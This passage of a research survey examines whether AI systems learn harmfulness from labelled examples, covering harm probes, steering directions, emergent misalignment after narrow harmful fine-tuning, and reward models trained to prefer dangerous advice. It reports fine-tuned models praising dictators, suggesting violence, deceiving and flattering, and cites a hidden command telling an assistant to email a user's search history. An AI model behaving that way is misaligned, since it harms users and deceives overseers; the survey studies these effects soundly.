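The labels may have allowed a much simpler rule based on whether each request was a question. ForbiddenQuestions and BeaverTailsEval consist largely of questions, while Alpaca consists largely of instructions, so a probe could separate the training requests fairly well with this rule. The harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench are mostly phrased as instructions, so the same probe would miss nearly all of them. Wang and colleagues do not report how many requests of each form their collections contained, so readers cannot tell how well the rule would have fitted.

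Flagging every question cannot be the whole explanation for the probes' results. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) gives a question about the difference between hardwood and softwood as a typical item from Dolly, and an instruction to suggest ways of getting and using firearms illegally as a typical item from AdvBench. A probe that flagged every question would have wrongly flagged many Dolly items, but the probes classified at least 79% of Dolly correctly. The rule "flag questions about something suspicious" fits better. It would pass most of Dolly, catch the harmful training requests and miss harmful instructions. A probe following this rule could still be responding to harmful content, but only when that content came as a question. Researchers could check by turning AdvBench's instructions into questions and testing the same probes again.

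Question form also does little to explain the bread result. For that experiment, the team trained new probes on AdvBench and other harmful collections, and AdvBench's requests are instructions, like Alpaca's. But every training request phrased in AdvBench's style was harmful, so the probes could have learned to detect that style instead of harm. The labels fitted both rules, just as the six labelled events discussed earlier fitted three.

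The failure may therefore be due to the choice of examples as much as to learning from labels. When all the harmful cases come from one source and all the harmless ones from another, the learner cannot tell from the labels whether to detect harm or the source. An obvious next step would be to add some of the bread requests to the training set, labelled "harmless". They would still be isolated examples, but they would be evidence that neither the wording nor the source makes a request harmful. The paper does not report such a test.

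### A direction for harmfulness

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, reached a more favourable result with a simpler method. They treated the activations for a token as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They averaged the points for harmful requests, averaged those for harmless requests, and subtracted:

$$v=\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

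The result $v$ is the *direction* from the harmless average to the harmful one. The team studied three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

The researchers had to separate harmfulness from refusal, because a chat model refuses most harmful requests and accepts most harmless ones. In a chat model's input, a few fixed markers follow the user's request to end the user's turn. When the researchers removed these markers, the share of AdvBench requests that the three models refused fell from 100% to 85%, from 96% to 59% and from 98% to 81%. This suggested that refusal is determined largely while the models process the markers, so the researchers compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last marker.

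The researchers averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model had refused and, separately, for harmless requests that it had accepted. They then checked which average was closer to each request that the model had handled badly. These were harmful requests that it had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused, such as "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?" At the last token of the request, the accepted harmful requests were mostly closer to the harmful average, and the refused harmless ones to the harmless average. At the last marker, this reversed, and requests grouped by whether the model would refuse them.

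The team then *steered* the models by adding the harmfulness direction $v$ to their activations as they processed a request. This made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, but steering along a separate refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%, so refusals could not show what either direction represented. The team therefore added a question after each request asking whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. If steering made a request register as more harmful, the model should answer "Certainly", which sounds less like a refusal than "No". Steering harmless requests along the harmfulness direction switched answers from "No" to "Certainly", while steering them along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". Steering harmful requests the opposite way along the harmfulness direction produced "No".

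Changing the activations changed the model's answer about harm. This is better evidence than a probe's score, because a probe can succeed by using information that the model doesn't use. The comparison between the two directions is harder to interpret, because the team applied the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question but applied the refusal direction to all the tokens. The refusal direction had little effect when applied only to the earlier tokens.

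It is also doubtful that the direction represents harm in particular. The team got similar results when the added question asked whether the prompt encouraged wrongdoing or conflicted with ethical standards. A direction that represented wrongdoing, or anything people commonly disapprove of, could produce similar results with all three versions of the question. Separating harm from wrongdoing would require requests that involve harmless wrongs, such as breaking a trivial promise, and justified harms, such as an amputation that saves a patient's life.

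There may not be a single direction. Zhao and colleagues computed one for each category of harmful request and compared them on a scale where 1 means that two directions are the same and 0 that they are unrelated. In one model, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 to the directions for other categories. The corresponding figure for the refusal directions was 0.89. The team then used different directions to try to make the model answer "No" about requests involving hate, harassment and violence. That category's own direction succeeded every time, as did the one for adult content. The direction for political campaigning succeeded 32% of the time, and the average of all categories 52%. These results are roughly what one would expect if Bradley is right that harm is a jumble, although requests can also differ in topic without differing in the kind of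 harm.

### Why the two studies differ

| | Wang and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | One collection at a time, often of questions | Mainly AdvBench and JailbreakBench, mostly instructions |
| Harmless examples | Alpaca in the main test | Alpaca and part of XSTest |
| Activations | Last token of the prompt, last layer | Last token of the request, before the markers, in all layers |
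| Main test | Sorting requests from unseen collections | Changing the model's answer about harm |

The data probably matter most. In the second study, both the harmful requests and Alpaca's harmless ones were mostly instructions, so a rule about questions would not have separated them. The harmless examples from XSTest contained words such as "kill", which made a rule about alarming words less useful. Zhao and colleagues also used their averages to build a detector, which classifies a request as harmful if its activations are closer to the harmful average. It correctly classified as harmless between 79% and 100% of the XSTest prompts that the models had wrongly refused, though it had the advantage of being built with other examples from XSTest.

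Token position is a less convincing explanation. Wang and colleagues do not say whether their last token came before or after the markers. If it came after, their probes may have detected refusal more easily than harmfulness. But chat models refuse nearly all of AdvBench, so a probe that had learned to detect refusal should have caught most of it. Their probes caught less than half.

Much of the remaining difference in results comes from the tests used. A steering experiment can show that a model represents something close to harmfulness, while a test on unseen collections shows whether a particular set of labels has taught a probe to find it. Zhao and colleagues' detector had the same trouble with an unseen collection, the harmful texts in OpenAI's moderation dataset, many of which are online comments rather than requests. With averages from Qwen2 and Llama 3, it caught only 20% to 53% of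 the texts in each category.

Adding a small number of harmful examples from the same dataset, such as 50, raised this to between 83% and 96%. These figures are limited evidence for learning from labels because they cover only harmful texts. The added examples were all harmful too, so the detector could have improved by learning to flag anything that resembled the dataset. The detector based on Llama 2 caught 80% to 94% without extra examples. The paper suggests that Llama 2 represents different kinds of harm more similarly. A simpler explanation is that this detector flags most texts, whether harmful or safe. On ToxicChat, another dataset, it correctly cleared only 35% of the safe texts.

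### When averages over a few cases are enough

Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, explain when such averages can work. They took an image network that had learned to recognise 1,000 kinds of thing and tested it on 1,000 kinds it had never seen, including two mammals, the coati and the numbat. Their method was the simplest form of a prototype theory of concepts. For each pair of new kinds, they averaged the network's activations for a few labelled photographs of each, then assigned every further photograph to the nearer average.

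The method was right 98.6% of the time with five photographs of each kind and 92.0% with one. With raw pixels or an untrained network instead, accuracy was only about 50% to 65%, where 50% is chance. The labels and the learning rule were the same, so the difference came from the representation, which acts as the learner's prior bias. That bias need not come from labels, since networks trained on images without category labels also did well.

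To predict the errors, the researchers treat all the examples of a concept as a cloud of points. Suppose a learner has $m$ labelled examples from each of two clouds, $a$ and $b$. Its error rate on new members of $a$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies more than $\mathrm{SNR}_a$ standard deviations above the mean. The main terms of this signal-to-noise ratio are

$$\mathrm{SNR}_a=\frac12\,\frac{\|\Delta x_0\|^2+\left(R_b^2/R_a^2-1\right)/m}{\sqrt{D_a^{-1}/m+\|\Delta x_0\cdot U_b\|^2/m+\|\Delta x_0\cdot U_a\|^2}}$$

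The formula depends on four properties of the clouds:

- *Distance*: $\|\Delta x_0\|$ is the distance between the centres, measured against the size of cloud $a$. Clouds that are further apart are easier to separate.
- *Relative size*: $R_a$ and $R_b$ are the clouds' radii. With few examples, the learner makes more mistakes about members of the larger cloud. In one pair of flowers, it recognised one kind 87% of the time and the other 44%.
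- *Dimension*: $D_a$ is roughly the number of directions in which the members of $a$ vary. If the variation is spread over many directions, less of it affects any one comparison.
- *Overlap*: $\Delta x_0\cdot U_a$ measures how much the members of $a$ vary along the line between the two centres, and $\Delta x_0\cdot U_b$ does the same for $b$.

Only the first and last properties still matter when $m$ is very large. Suppose the clouds are the same size, the distance is 1 and $D_a$ is 10. The table gives the error rate when both squared overlaps are 0.04 and when both are 0.25.

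| Labelled examples of each kind | Overlap 0.04 | Overlap 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 26% |
| 5 | 3% | 19% |
| Unlimited | 0.6% | 16% |

With the smaller overlap, five examples are nearly enough. With the larger one, the error never falls below 16%, however many examples the learner gets, because even exact values for both centres leave out how the clouds spread around them. A classifier that also used the spread could do better with the same labels.

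According to the theory, averaging over labelled requests can remove differences in phrasing if they are unrelated to the harm labels. In a fair sample, both the harmful and the harmless requests include some questions and some instructions, so differences in phrasing mostly cancel out. If nearly all the harmful examples are questions and nearly all the harmless ones are instructions, the difference in phrasing becomes part of $\Delta x_0$, and a thousand more examples from the same sources would only make the estimate of that difference more precise. The formula doesn't account for this problem, because it assumes that new cases come from the same clouds as the labelled ones.

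Harm is also harder to learn than a concept such as "coati", because a harm detector must distinguish harm from everything else that people ask for, whereas Sorscher and colleagues compared one kind of thing with another. If harmless requests form the larger and more varied cloud, the formula predicts that a detector trained on few examples will make more mistakes on harmless requests (false alarms) than on harmful ones. If different categories of harm have different directions, a single average may represent none of them well.

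The theory may also apply to brains. The five-example method separated pairs of objects with 84% accuracy using recordings of neurons in a high-level visual area of macaques. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* reports that the same geometric properties predict errors in classification based on human brain activity. Neither result concerns harm, which has no characteristic appearance.

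### Training on many collections

If a probe trained on one collection learns that collection's style, a developer could train on many collections instead. Fomin, who works for the AI security company Zenity, assembled 18 collections containing 105,000 prompts in total. He merged two similar ones, then trained a probe on all the collections but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each collection. He measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. For Llama 3.1 8B, AUC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same collections and 0.912 when the test collection was left out of training.

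That is a much smaller drop than Wang and colleagues found, partly because AUC depends only on how prompts rank against each other. A probe can have a high AUC and still put the boundary in the wrong place. But variety also improved accuracy, which is a stricter measure. On HarmBench, Wang's probes for this model had an accuracy of 29% after training on BeaverTailsEval and 7.5% after training on ForbiddenQuestions. Fomin's probe reached 43% at the last token of the user's message and 65% at the last marker, though the 65% may partly reflect signs of refusal. It still missed at least a third of the harmful requests.

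Fomin's probes could also use shortcuts. Six of his collections contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so for these, identifying the collection was enough to determine the label. A separate classifier identified a prompt's collection 96.6% of the time. Fomin also broke the activations down into simpler features and found that 28% to 44% of the features that mattered most to the probes depended on having particular collections in the training data. Standard corrections did not close the gap.

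David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, report that the earlier study found no causal link between these shortcut features and the drop in performance. Some of the drop may have nothing to do with harm. Fomin's malicious prompts include hidden commands, such as one in a product description for an AI assistant to email someone's search history to a stranger. A probe that misses such a command might still recognise ordinary harmful requests well.

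Two other papers from 2026 give more optimistic accounts of what the activations contain. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) learned a harm direction for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B from a large labelled dataset. Activations for harmful prompts were unrelated to this direction in the early layers, then moved steadily towards it, while those for benign prompts showed no consistent trend. The pattern also appeared in three other model families and persisted after paraphrasing. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trained probes on the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B and reported F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks. These scores alone are poor evidence for the paper's conclusion that a simple linear boundary separates safe from unsafe content in the activations, because the probes have 12.6 million parameters, thousands of times more than such a boundary would need.

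David and Fomin improved generalisation without changing the labels. After each prompt, they added a short instruction to begin the reply by classifying the input as malicious or benign, and the probe read the activations at the end of this instruction. On collections the probes had not seen, this raised AUC by an average of 3.8 points for Llama and 3.2 for Gemma, but only 0.6 for Qwen, which was already close to the maximum. In Gemma, the instruction seems to have made malicious prompts from different sources differ from benign ones in the same way. A probe's AUC on sources missing from its training data rose from 0.74 to 0.93.

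David and Fomin then replaced "malicious/benign" with "A/B" without explaining the letters. The gains were nearly the same as with the real class names, at 3.6 points for Llama and 2.7 for Gemma. An irrelevant fact about the ocean had no effect on Llama and a smaller effect on Gemma. Naming the real classes helped mainly when the detector was allowed very few false alarms. David and Fomin do not claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself, and the model could not have learned what to look for from the letters "A" and "B".

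## What narrow harmful training does to a pretrained model

Researchers can find out what a pretrained model already represents by fine-tuning it on one kind of harm and checking what else changes. If the model learns only what the examples cover, training it to give bad medical advice should not affect its answers about politics or marriage. If those answers get worse too, the training seems to have acted on a broader concept that the model already had.

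In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported an effect of this kind and called it *emergent misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. Afterwards, when asked questions unrelated to code, the model sometimes praised dictators or suggested violence as a way to make money quickly. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rate of such answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when Betley's team presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.

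The model learns to imitate the insecure code, which nobody marks as harmful, so these examples are not strictly labelled cases. But they come without explanations, so they are just as isolated as labelled cases, and they fit more than one lesson, including "write insecure code" and "behave badly".

### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated why models trained on narrow harmful data become misaligned more broadly. They fine-tuned a chat model on about 6,000 bad answers to medical questions. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned replies to about 40% of general ones.

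The team first tried to prevent the spread by adding good advice on other subjects to the training data. These examples contradict the rule "give bad advice about everything", so a learner that dropped every contradicted rule would have dropped it. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad. The researchers had to reduce the bad advice to a twelfth of the examples to eliminate the general misalignment, and at that level the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

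They succeeded with a penalty. During training they minimised

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{medical}}+\lambda D$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{medical}}$ is the loss on the bad medical answers. It is low when the model gives those answers a high probability. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities on non-medical questions have moved from the original model's, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. With a heavy enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. So the model is able to learn the narrow lesson, but ordinary training doesn't lead it there.

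The researchers compared the narrow and general solutions in three ways:

- *Efficiency*: after fine-tuning, researchers can scale the change in the model's weights up or down. The team measured the loss on the medical training data at many sizes. The general solution had a lower loss even when each solution was at its own best size, and its best size was usually smaller.
- *Stability*: they replaced the learned change $x$ with $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x+\varepsilon y$, where $y$ is random noise at right angles to $x$. As $\varepsilon$ grows, the change turns away from what the model learned. At every level of noise, the narrow solution's loss rose more.
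- *What happens without the penalty*: they removed the penalty from a model that had learned the narrow solution and continued training on the medical data. The model went back to the general solution.

The first comparison is slightly unfair because the penalty gave the narrow model a second goal, which usually makes a model somewhat worse at the first. The third comparison doesn't have this problem. After the penalty was removed, nothing in the training data rewarded bad answers outside medicine, yet the model began to give them again.

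A model that is bad at everything fits bad *medical* answers better than a specialist does, possibly because the specialist has to distinguish medical questions from others and the loss penalises confident mistakes severely. Suppose that a narrow model gives the bad answer a probability of 99% on 95 out of 100 medical questions, but misclassifies the other five (it might treat jaw pain as a dental matter) and gives the bad answer only 1%. A general model gives it 90% every time. The narrow model has the higher average probability, 94%, but its loss, the average of $-\ln p$, is 0.24, compared with 0.11 for the general model. These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that real models make such mistakes often enough to matter.

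Even if the explanation is right, it assumes that a single adjustment can make the model bad at everything, and it doesn't explain why bad medical advice and praise for dictators depend on the same adjustment. That connection must come from earlier training. Soligo and colleagues report that the general solution influences the model's predictions on text like its pretraining data more than the narrow one does. This is an inductive bias of the kind the counting arguments require, but here it leads away from the lesson the examples cover.

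The team also found that tests can miss general misalignment. A model trained with a lighter penalty could give no misaligned answers at first, but scaling up the learned change brought the general misalignment back. The model had still learned it, but the penalty had kept it too weak to show in the model's answers.

### Reward models that learn to prefer bad advice

Training a reward model is closer to learning from labels, because people train it on judgments of which of two answers is better. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) gave 1,000 pairs of answers from a single domain, either medicine or finance, to two widely used reward models, one built on Llama and one on Qwen. In each pair, the harmful answer was labelled as the better one.

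The harmful answers sounded plausible. In one pair, a parent writes that her two-year-old has just had a first seizure during a fever. The sound answer says that a doctor must see the child today, and the harmful one says that there is usually no need to hurry. The researchers matched the sound and harmful answers for length and cautious wording so that neither feature would reveal which was harmful. They tested the models on pairs from eight domains, written by a different language model. As a control, they trained another copy on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the more polite one was labelled as better.

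The table shows how often the Llama-based model scored the harmful answer higher.

| Test pairs | Before | Politeness control | Medical training | Financial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice in eight domains | 0% | 9.5% | 87.6% | 97.6% |
| Relationship advice only | 0% | 2% | 55% | 90% |
| Eight open-ended questions | 0.5% | 0.1% | 17% | 37% |
| – trouble with a husband | 0% | 0% | 69% | 90% |
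| – ruling the world | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% |
| – figures from history | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

The first row includes the domain that each model was trained on, but the results for the other seven domains are nearly as high. A thousand verdicts about medicine were enough to reverse the model's preferences about law, sport and home repairs. The control shows that most of this was due to the harmful content rather than to fine-tuning itself. The control is imperfect because its politer answers were also longer and more cautious, which may explain some of its 9.5%.

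The lower rows show that the preference for harm spread only partly to the open-ended questions, which are the eight that Betley's team used. It carried over to the questions that resemble requests for advice, but hardly to the one about historical figures. The effect was stronger in the Qwen-based model, which preferred the harmful answer in 24% of the open-ended pairs after medical training and 51% after financial training. The general pattern across questions was the same.

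A second limit is that the two Llama-based models trained on harm still chose correctly at least 85% of the time on the safety part of RewardBench 2, a standard test, though their scores fell by between 6.6 and 11 points. Puri and Prakash conclude that the models had learned something narrower than harmfulness in general. A fair description of what they learned would be "plausible but harmful advice".

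They also looked at how the reversal happens. A reward model computes a list of activations $h$ for the last token of an answer and multiplies it by a fixed list of weights $w$, so a smaller angle between $h$ and $w$ means a higher score. Before training, the average angle was 77.9° for sound answers and 92.8° for harmful ones, a gap of 14.9°. Politeness training reduced the gap to 1.2°, with sound answers still having the smaller angle. Harmful training reversed the gap, making the average angle for harmful answers between 1.0° and 1.4° smaller than for sound ones.

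On average, the original model scored the sound answer 37 points above the harmful one, while the models trained on harm scored the harmful answer about three points above the sound one. The nearly complete reversal in the percentages therefore reflects only a weak preference for the harmful answer. Any narrow training seems to remove most of the distinction that the score depends on, and a small further change is then enough to reverse what remains. The experiments have not shown that this loss is necessary for the reversal.

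Language models trained on the same pairs changed much less. Before this training, the Llama model underlying the first reward model gave the harmful answer the higher probability in about 25% of pairs. Training it to imitate the harmful answers raised this share to 54–56%, and training it on the comparisons raised it to 67–71%.

### How the effect fades with distance

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that a model's apparent general turn to evil is ordinary generalisation, strongest near the training data and weaker further away. They collected 822 real user prompts that a model could answer in a harmful way. Before any harmful training, they recorded the model's activations for each prompt and measured how far these were from its average activations for the harmful training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and had another model score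 its answers for evilness from 0 to 100.

Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the further a prompt was from the training data, the less evil the answers tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73. Before the harmful training, the correlation was only −0.07, so the distant prompts were not simply harder to answer badly.

Two choices make the correlation look stronger than it might otherwise. The researchers sorted the prompts into groups of up to 20 and correlated the groups' averages, which removes much of the variation between individual prompts. They also report the layer where each model's correlation was strongest, although it appeared in many others. A possible confound is that open-ended prompts, which leave the model more freedom, tended to lie closer to the three datasets of bad advice. But distance also predicted evilness for the dataset of insecure code, and open-ended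 prompts did not lie closer to that one.

The same team changed the format of the training data but kept the content. They rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, for instance, and turned insecure code into answers to someone asking for advice. On average, this reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5%. If a model had learned "do harm" from the content, changing the format should not have had such a large effect.

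Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regular relationship between the trained domain and any other. Let $p_{\text{in}}$ be the rate of unsafe answers in the trained domain and $p_{\text{out}}$ the rate elsewhere. Then approximately

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}})=\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that going from 50% to 84% counts as one step and going from 84% to 98% as another. Each pair of domains has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but five models from different families fell on roughly the same line. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line. A developer who weakened the spread in this way would also weaken what the model learned in the trained domain.

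Different models share these lines, which suggests that the relations between domains come from something the models have in common, such as similar pretraining text. But the lines are less reliable for a new model. When the researchers predicted each model's unsafe answers from the other four, the predictions typically explained about two thirds of the variation.

The slope did change when the team trained only three neighbouring layers. After medical training, the slope for do-it-yourself advice was 0.63 with the first three layers and 0.37 with the last three, so a developer can also favour the narrow lesson by training only the last layers. This didn't work for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), which spread to other domains almost completely whichever layers the team trained. Similarity of subject therefore can't be the only factor, since some behaviours spread further than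 others between equally distant domains.

Surface features of the training data can also make a change appear broad. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice, which made it misaligned, and then on safe financial advice. It recovered on general questions after about 40 examples, and a second round of risky advice had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the team made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again. They attribute most of the rapid recovery to length, so the result gives less support to the hope of teaching harmlessness from one domain. They did reproduce the original misalignment, but the internal warning signs that earlier researchers had described did not reliably accompany it.

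### Whether there is one direction for misalignment

Soligo and colleagues report that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converge on the same direction in their activations. Adding this direction can make a model behave worse, and removing it can make the model behave better, as with the harmfulness direction described earlier. If every kind of harmful training moved a model in the same direction, that would be good evidence that the examples are tied to a single concept.

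Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with more varied data, using a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. In one model, the directions for medical and financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, which agrees with the earlier result. The similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. In another model, the directions for medical advice and for the same advice written as code had a similarity of only 0.46.

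They also tried removing one direction from a model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the model's own direction reduced this to 1.3%, but removing the direction taken from a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. This result comes from one model with a low rate of misalignment, but it is hard to reconcile with a universal direction, and it suggests that the earlier agreement came partly from datasets that all consisted of advice.

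Nadaf looked for the common element before any harmful training. A chat model read the same answers twice, once after the speaker was described as dangerously reckless and once after the speaker was described as careful. Because the answers were identical, any difference in the activations came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf kept the four main directions of difference in each of four domains. The four sets of directions overlapped by 51%, compared with less than 0.1% expected by chance, and code shared fully in the overlap.

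He then blocked the shared directions throughout harmful fine-tuning, and the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking the same number of random directions changed nothing. When he added the shared directions to a model that had received no harmful training, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

These results come from one model with 14 billion parameters. Blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, giving bad medical advice. The spread may have stopped only because the model never learned that behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that the directions are responsible for the spread in particular.

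The two findings may be compatible. Li's team compared directions taken from models after harmful training, while Nadaf compared the effects of describing different speakers to a model before such training. Even if a model has a common representation of reckless speakers, training on code and training on advice could change the model in different ways.

### Harm, character or similarity

There are at least three ways to interpret these results. On the first, pretraining gives a model one concept of harm, and a few harmful examples change how it treats everything under that concept. On the second, the model learns from the examples to play a bad character, and it then produces whatever text such a character would. On the third, the examples change the model's answers to any prompt that it represents as similar to them.

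The idea of a single concept of harm fits the evidence least well. If it were right, different kinds of harmful behaviour should increase together. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets. It reported each change as a fraction of the largest possible increase, so a rise from 50% to 75% counts as 0.5. In one recent model, Gemma-4-31B, deception rose by 0.43 on average and none of the other seven behaviours by more than 0.07. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with the same overall rate of misalignment, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour.

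Some of this unevenness may be due to measurement, because the models already deceived in about half of the test cases or more before training, and "hallucination", another of the eight behaviours, need not be harmful. But the unevenness also fits the other results. The reward models trained on harm still did fairly well on a safety benchmark, and Rao and colleagues saw no strong sign of misalignment when they gave their misaligned model openly harmful requests. Training had mainly changed how that model answered innocent questions.

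The security-course control supports the idea that the model learns a bad character, because the code is the same but the speaker, who writes it for a class, means no harm. Anders Woodruff's dataset of unpopular tastes is even more suggestive. Its answers, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, are harmless, yet training on them can still make a model misaligned. This could hardly be explained by a concept of harm, but it might be explained by an association between odd tastes and unpleasant people.

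*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) offers more direct support. The researchers trained a model in behaviours such as cheating on tasks while it played a named part, for example "Competitor". The model then showed the behaviour mostly when playing that part. When they first trained the model to answer in that part as it would by default, the same later training spread to its ordinary behaviour in all nine conditions they tried. A behaviour seems to spread further when the model learns it in something close to its usual character. But the first stage of training also makes the two contexts more similar, so the third reading predicts the result as well.

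*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training may also damage a model's ability to keep different characters distinct. A model damaged in this way might give a cruel answer without having become a consistently cruel character.

Li's team reject the idea of a general evil character. When they prompted models to be evil, the evilness of the answers had an average correlation of only −0.08 with distance from the insecure-code data, compared with −0.75 after harmful fine-tuning. But the correlation under the evil prompt varied widely, from −0.66 to 0.69 in four models, and for the Olmo model it was about the same as after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning might also bring out a bad character more strongly in situations like those where the model learned it, as people can be ruthless at work and kind at home.

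Similarity makes the most precise predictions and has the widest support, but it explains less than it seems to. The distances are measured in a pretrained model's own activations, so a short distance between a question about a husband and a question about a seizure means that pretraining has taught the model to treat them alike, perhaps because both are requests for advice from someone who could come to harm. Distance also failed to predict the effect of small changes to a prompt, such as a paraphrase or a few random tokens at the end. These changes could considerably alter how evil an answer was, but their correlations with distance were between −0.23 and 0.07.

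Which reading is correct matters to a developer who trains a model on harmless behaviour in a few domains. If the model has one concept of harm, training in those domains could be enough to cover all the others. If it learns a character, good examples would teach it to act like a decent speaker, which might work well without teaching it what harm is. If generalisation depends on similarity to the training examples, each distant kind of case will need examples of its own. On all three readings, how far the examples generalise depends on a prior bias and on concepts the model acquired in pretraining.

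Some models are also much more susceptible than others. In the comparison by Domingues and colleagues, harmful training raised bad behaviour by 0.57 on average in the worst-affected model and by 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B. The effect on Qwen3.8-27B may have been so small because the fine-tuning method did not change an important part of its unusual design. The two newest of the eight models were the least affected, so results from older models may not apply to current ones.

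### An experiment that could separate the readings

Domingues and colleagues point out that supporters of each explanation have used different data, models and training methods, so their results can't be used to decide between the explanations. Even the security-course control, in which the user asks for flawed code in order to study it, removes both the speaker's bad intention and the harm from the code at once.

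A better experiment would separate the harmfulness of the advice from the character of the speaker. Researchers could train one model on harmful advice from a speaker who plainly means well but has been misinformed, and another on sound advice from a speaker who is plainly spiteful. The two training sets would need the same topics, format and length. The researchers would then ask both models questions that could be answered harmfully, some similar to the training data and others increasingly different from it.

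| Training answers | One concept of harm | Bad character | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful but well meant | Harmful answers at every distance | Few harmful answers to distant questions | Harmful answers mainly to nearby questions |
| Sound but spiteful | Few harmful answers | Harmful answers, even to distant questions | Spite towards nearby questions, few harmful answers |

The first row alone would not distinguish the character explanation from the similarity explanation, since both predict few harmful answers to distant questions, but the second row would. Woodruff's harmless tastes resemble the second row and give some support to the character explanation, though his speaker is merely eccentric. The first set of answers would be the hardest part, because a model might take repeated bad advice, however kindly put, as a sign of carelessness, which is also a character flaw.

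## Whether teaching principles and reasons adds to teaching cases

A developer who can't predict what a model will learn from its examples could try stating the lesson. She could write down what counts as harm, or explain why each case deserves its label. Either would give the model a framework, meaning stated principles or reasons. Some developers supply the principles each time a model judges a case. Others train a model on them in advance, hoping to influence what it later learns from examples.

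### Classifiers that read a policy

gpt-oss-safeguard, the OpenAI model that applies a written policy to a piece of content, comes in two sizes. For the main test in OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), researchers gave the model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels for all of them. The larger version was right 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%. These figures sound worse than they are. A model that judged each of ten policies correctly 93% of the time, independently, would get all ten right only 48% of the time.

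OpenAI built the two versions from the ordinary gpt-oss models, which scored about 32% when given the same policies. So training a model to apply principles seems to help even when it can already read them. On OpenAI's public moderation dataset, both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 score of 82.9%, and on ToxicChat they scored 79.3% and 79.9%. The ordinary models scored about two and a half to four points lower.

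OpenAI still suggests training a classifier on labels for more complex risks, because one trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better than a model that reads a policy. It gives no scores for such a classifier on the same tests, so the size of the gap is unknown. OpenAI recommends using a model that reads a policy when a harm is new or changing, or when a developer has too few examples. Labels are scarce or out of date then, which is a practical reason to use principles but doesn't imply that labels could never teach the same thing.

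The ability to read a policy may itself come from training on a great many cases. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a small classifier that accepts criteria written in ordinary language, and its developers prepared about 54 million samples to train it.

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Majumdar, Paul and colleagues compared principles with cases directly. They labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky according to its rules, and gave language models either Bluesky's written policy or a selection of earlier decisions in the prompt. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, the best model had an F1 score of 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with the decisions. But only 27 of these posts broke the rules, and catching one more would have raised the score by about 0.02, so the test could not have detected a modest advantage for either method.

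Bluesky's policy has three parts: short definitions of the labels, the principles behind them, and detailed rules about what each label covers and exempts. Adding the principles to the definitions helped some models, but adding the detailed rules helped all of them, largely by reducing the number of posts the models flagged. For this task, the exemptions seem to have been more useful than the principles.

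Majumdar and colleagues also tested Llama Guard, a safety classifier that Meta fine-tuned to apply a fixed list of harms. It had an F1 score of 0.14 on the random posts, while the model Meta built it from scored 0.44. Even when given Bluesky's full policy, Llama Guard still scored lower than that model. Learning one definition of harm thoroughly may make a model worse at applying another.

Comparing prompts that contain the policy with prompts that contain decisions shows which work better for a pretrained model, but not which kind of teaching could teach a model the concept of harm.

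### One set of examples, two lessons

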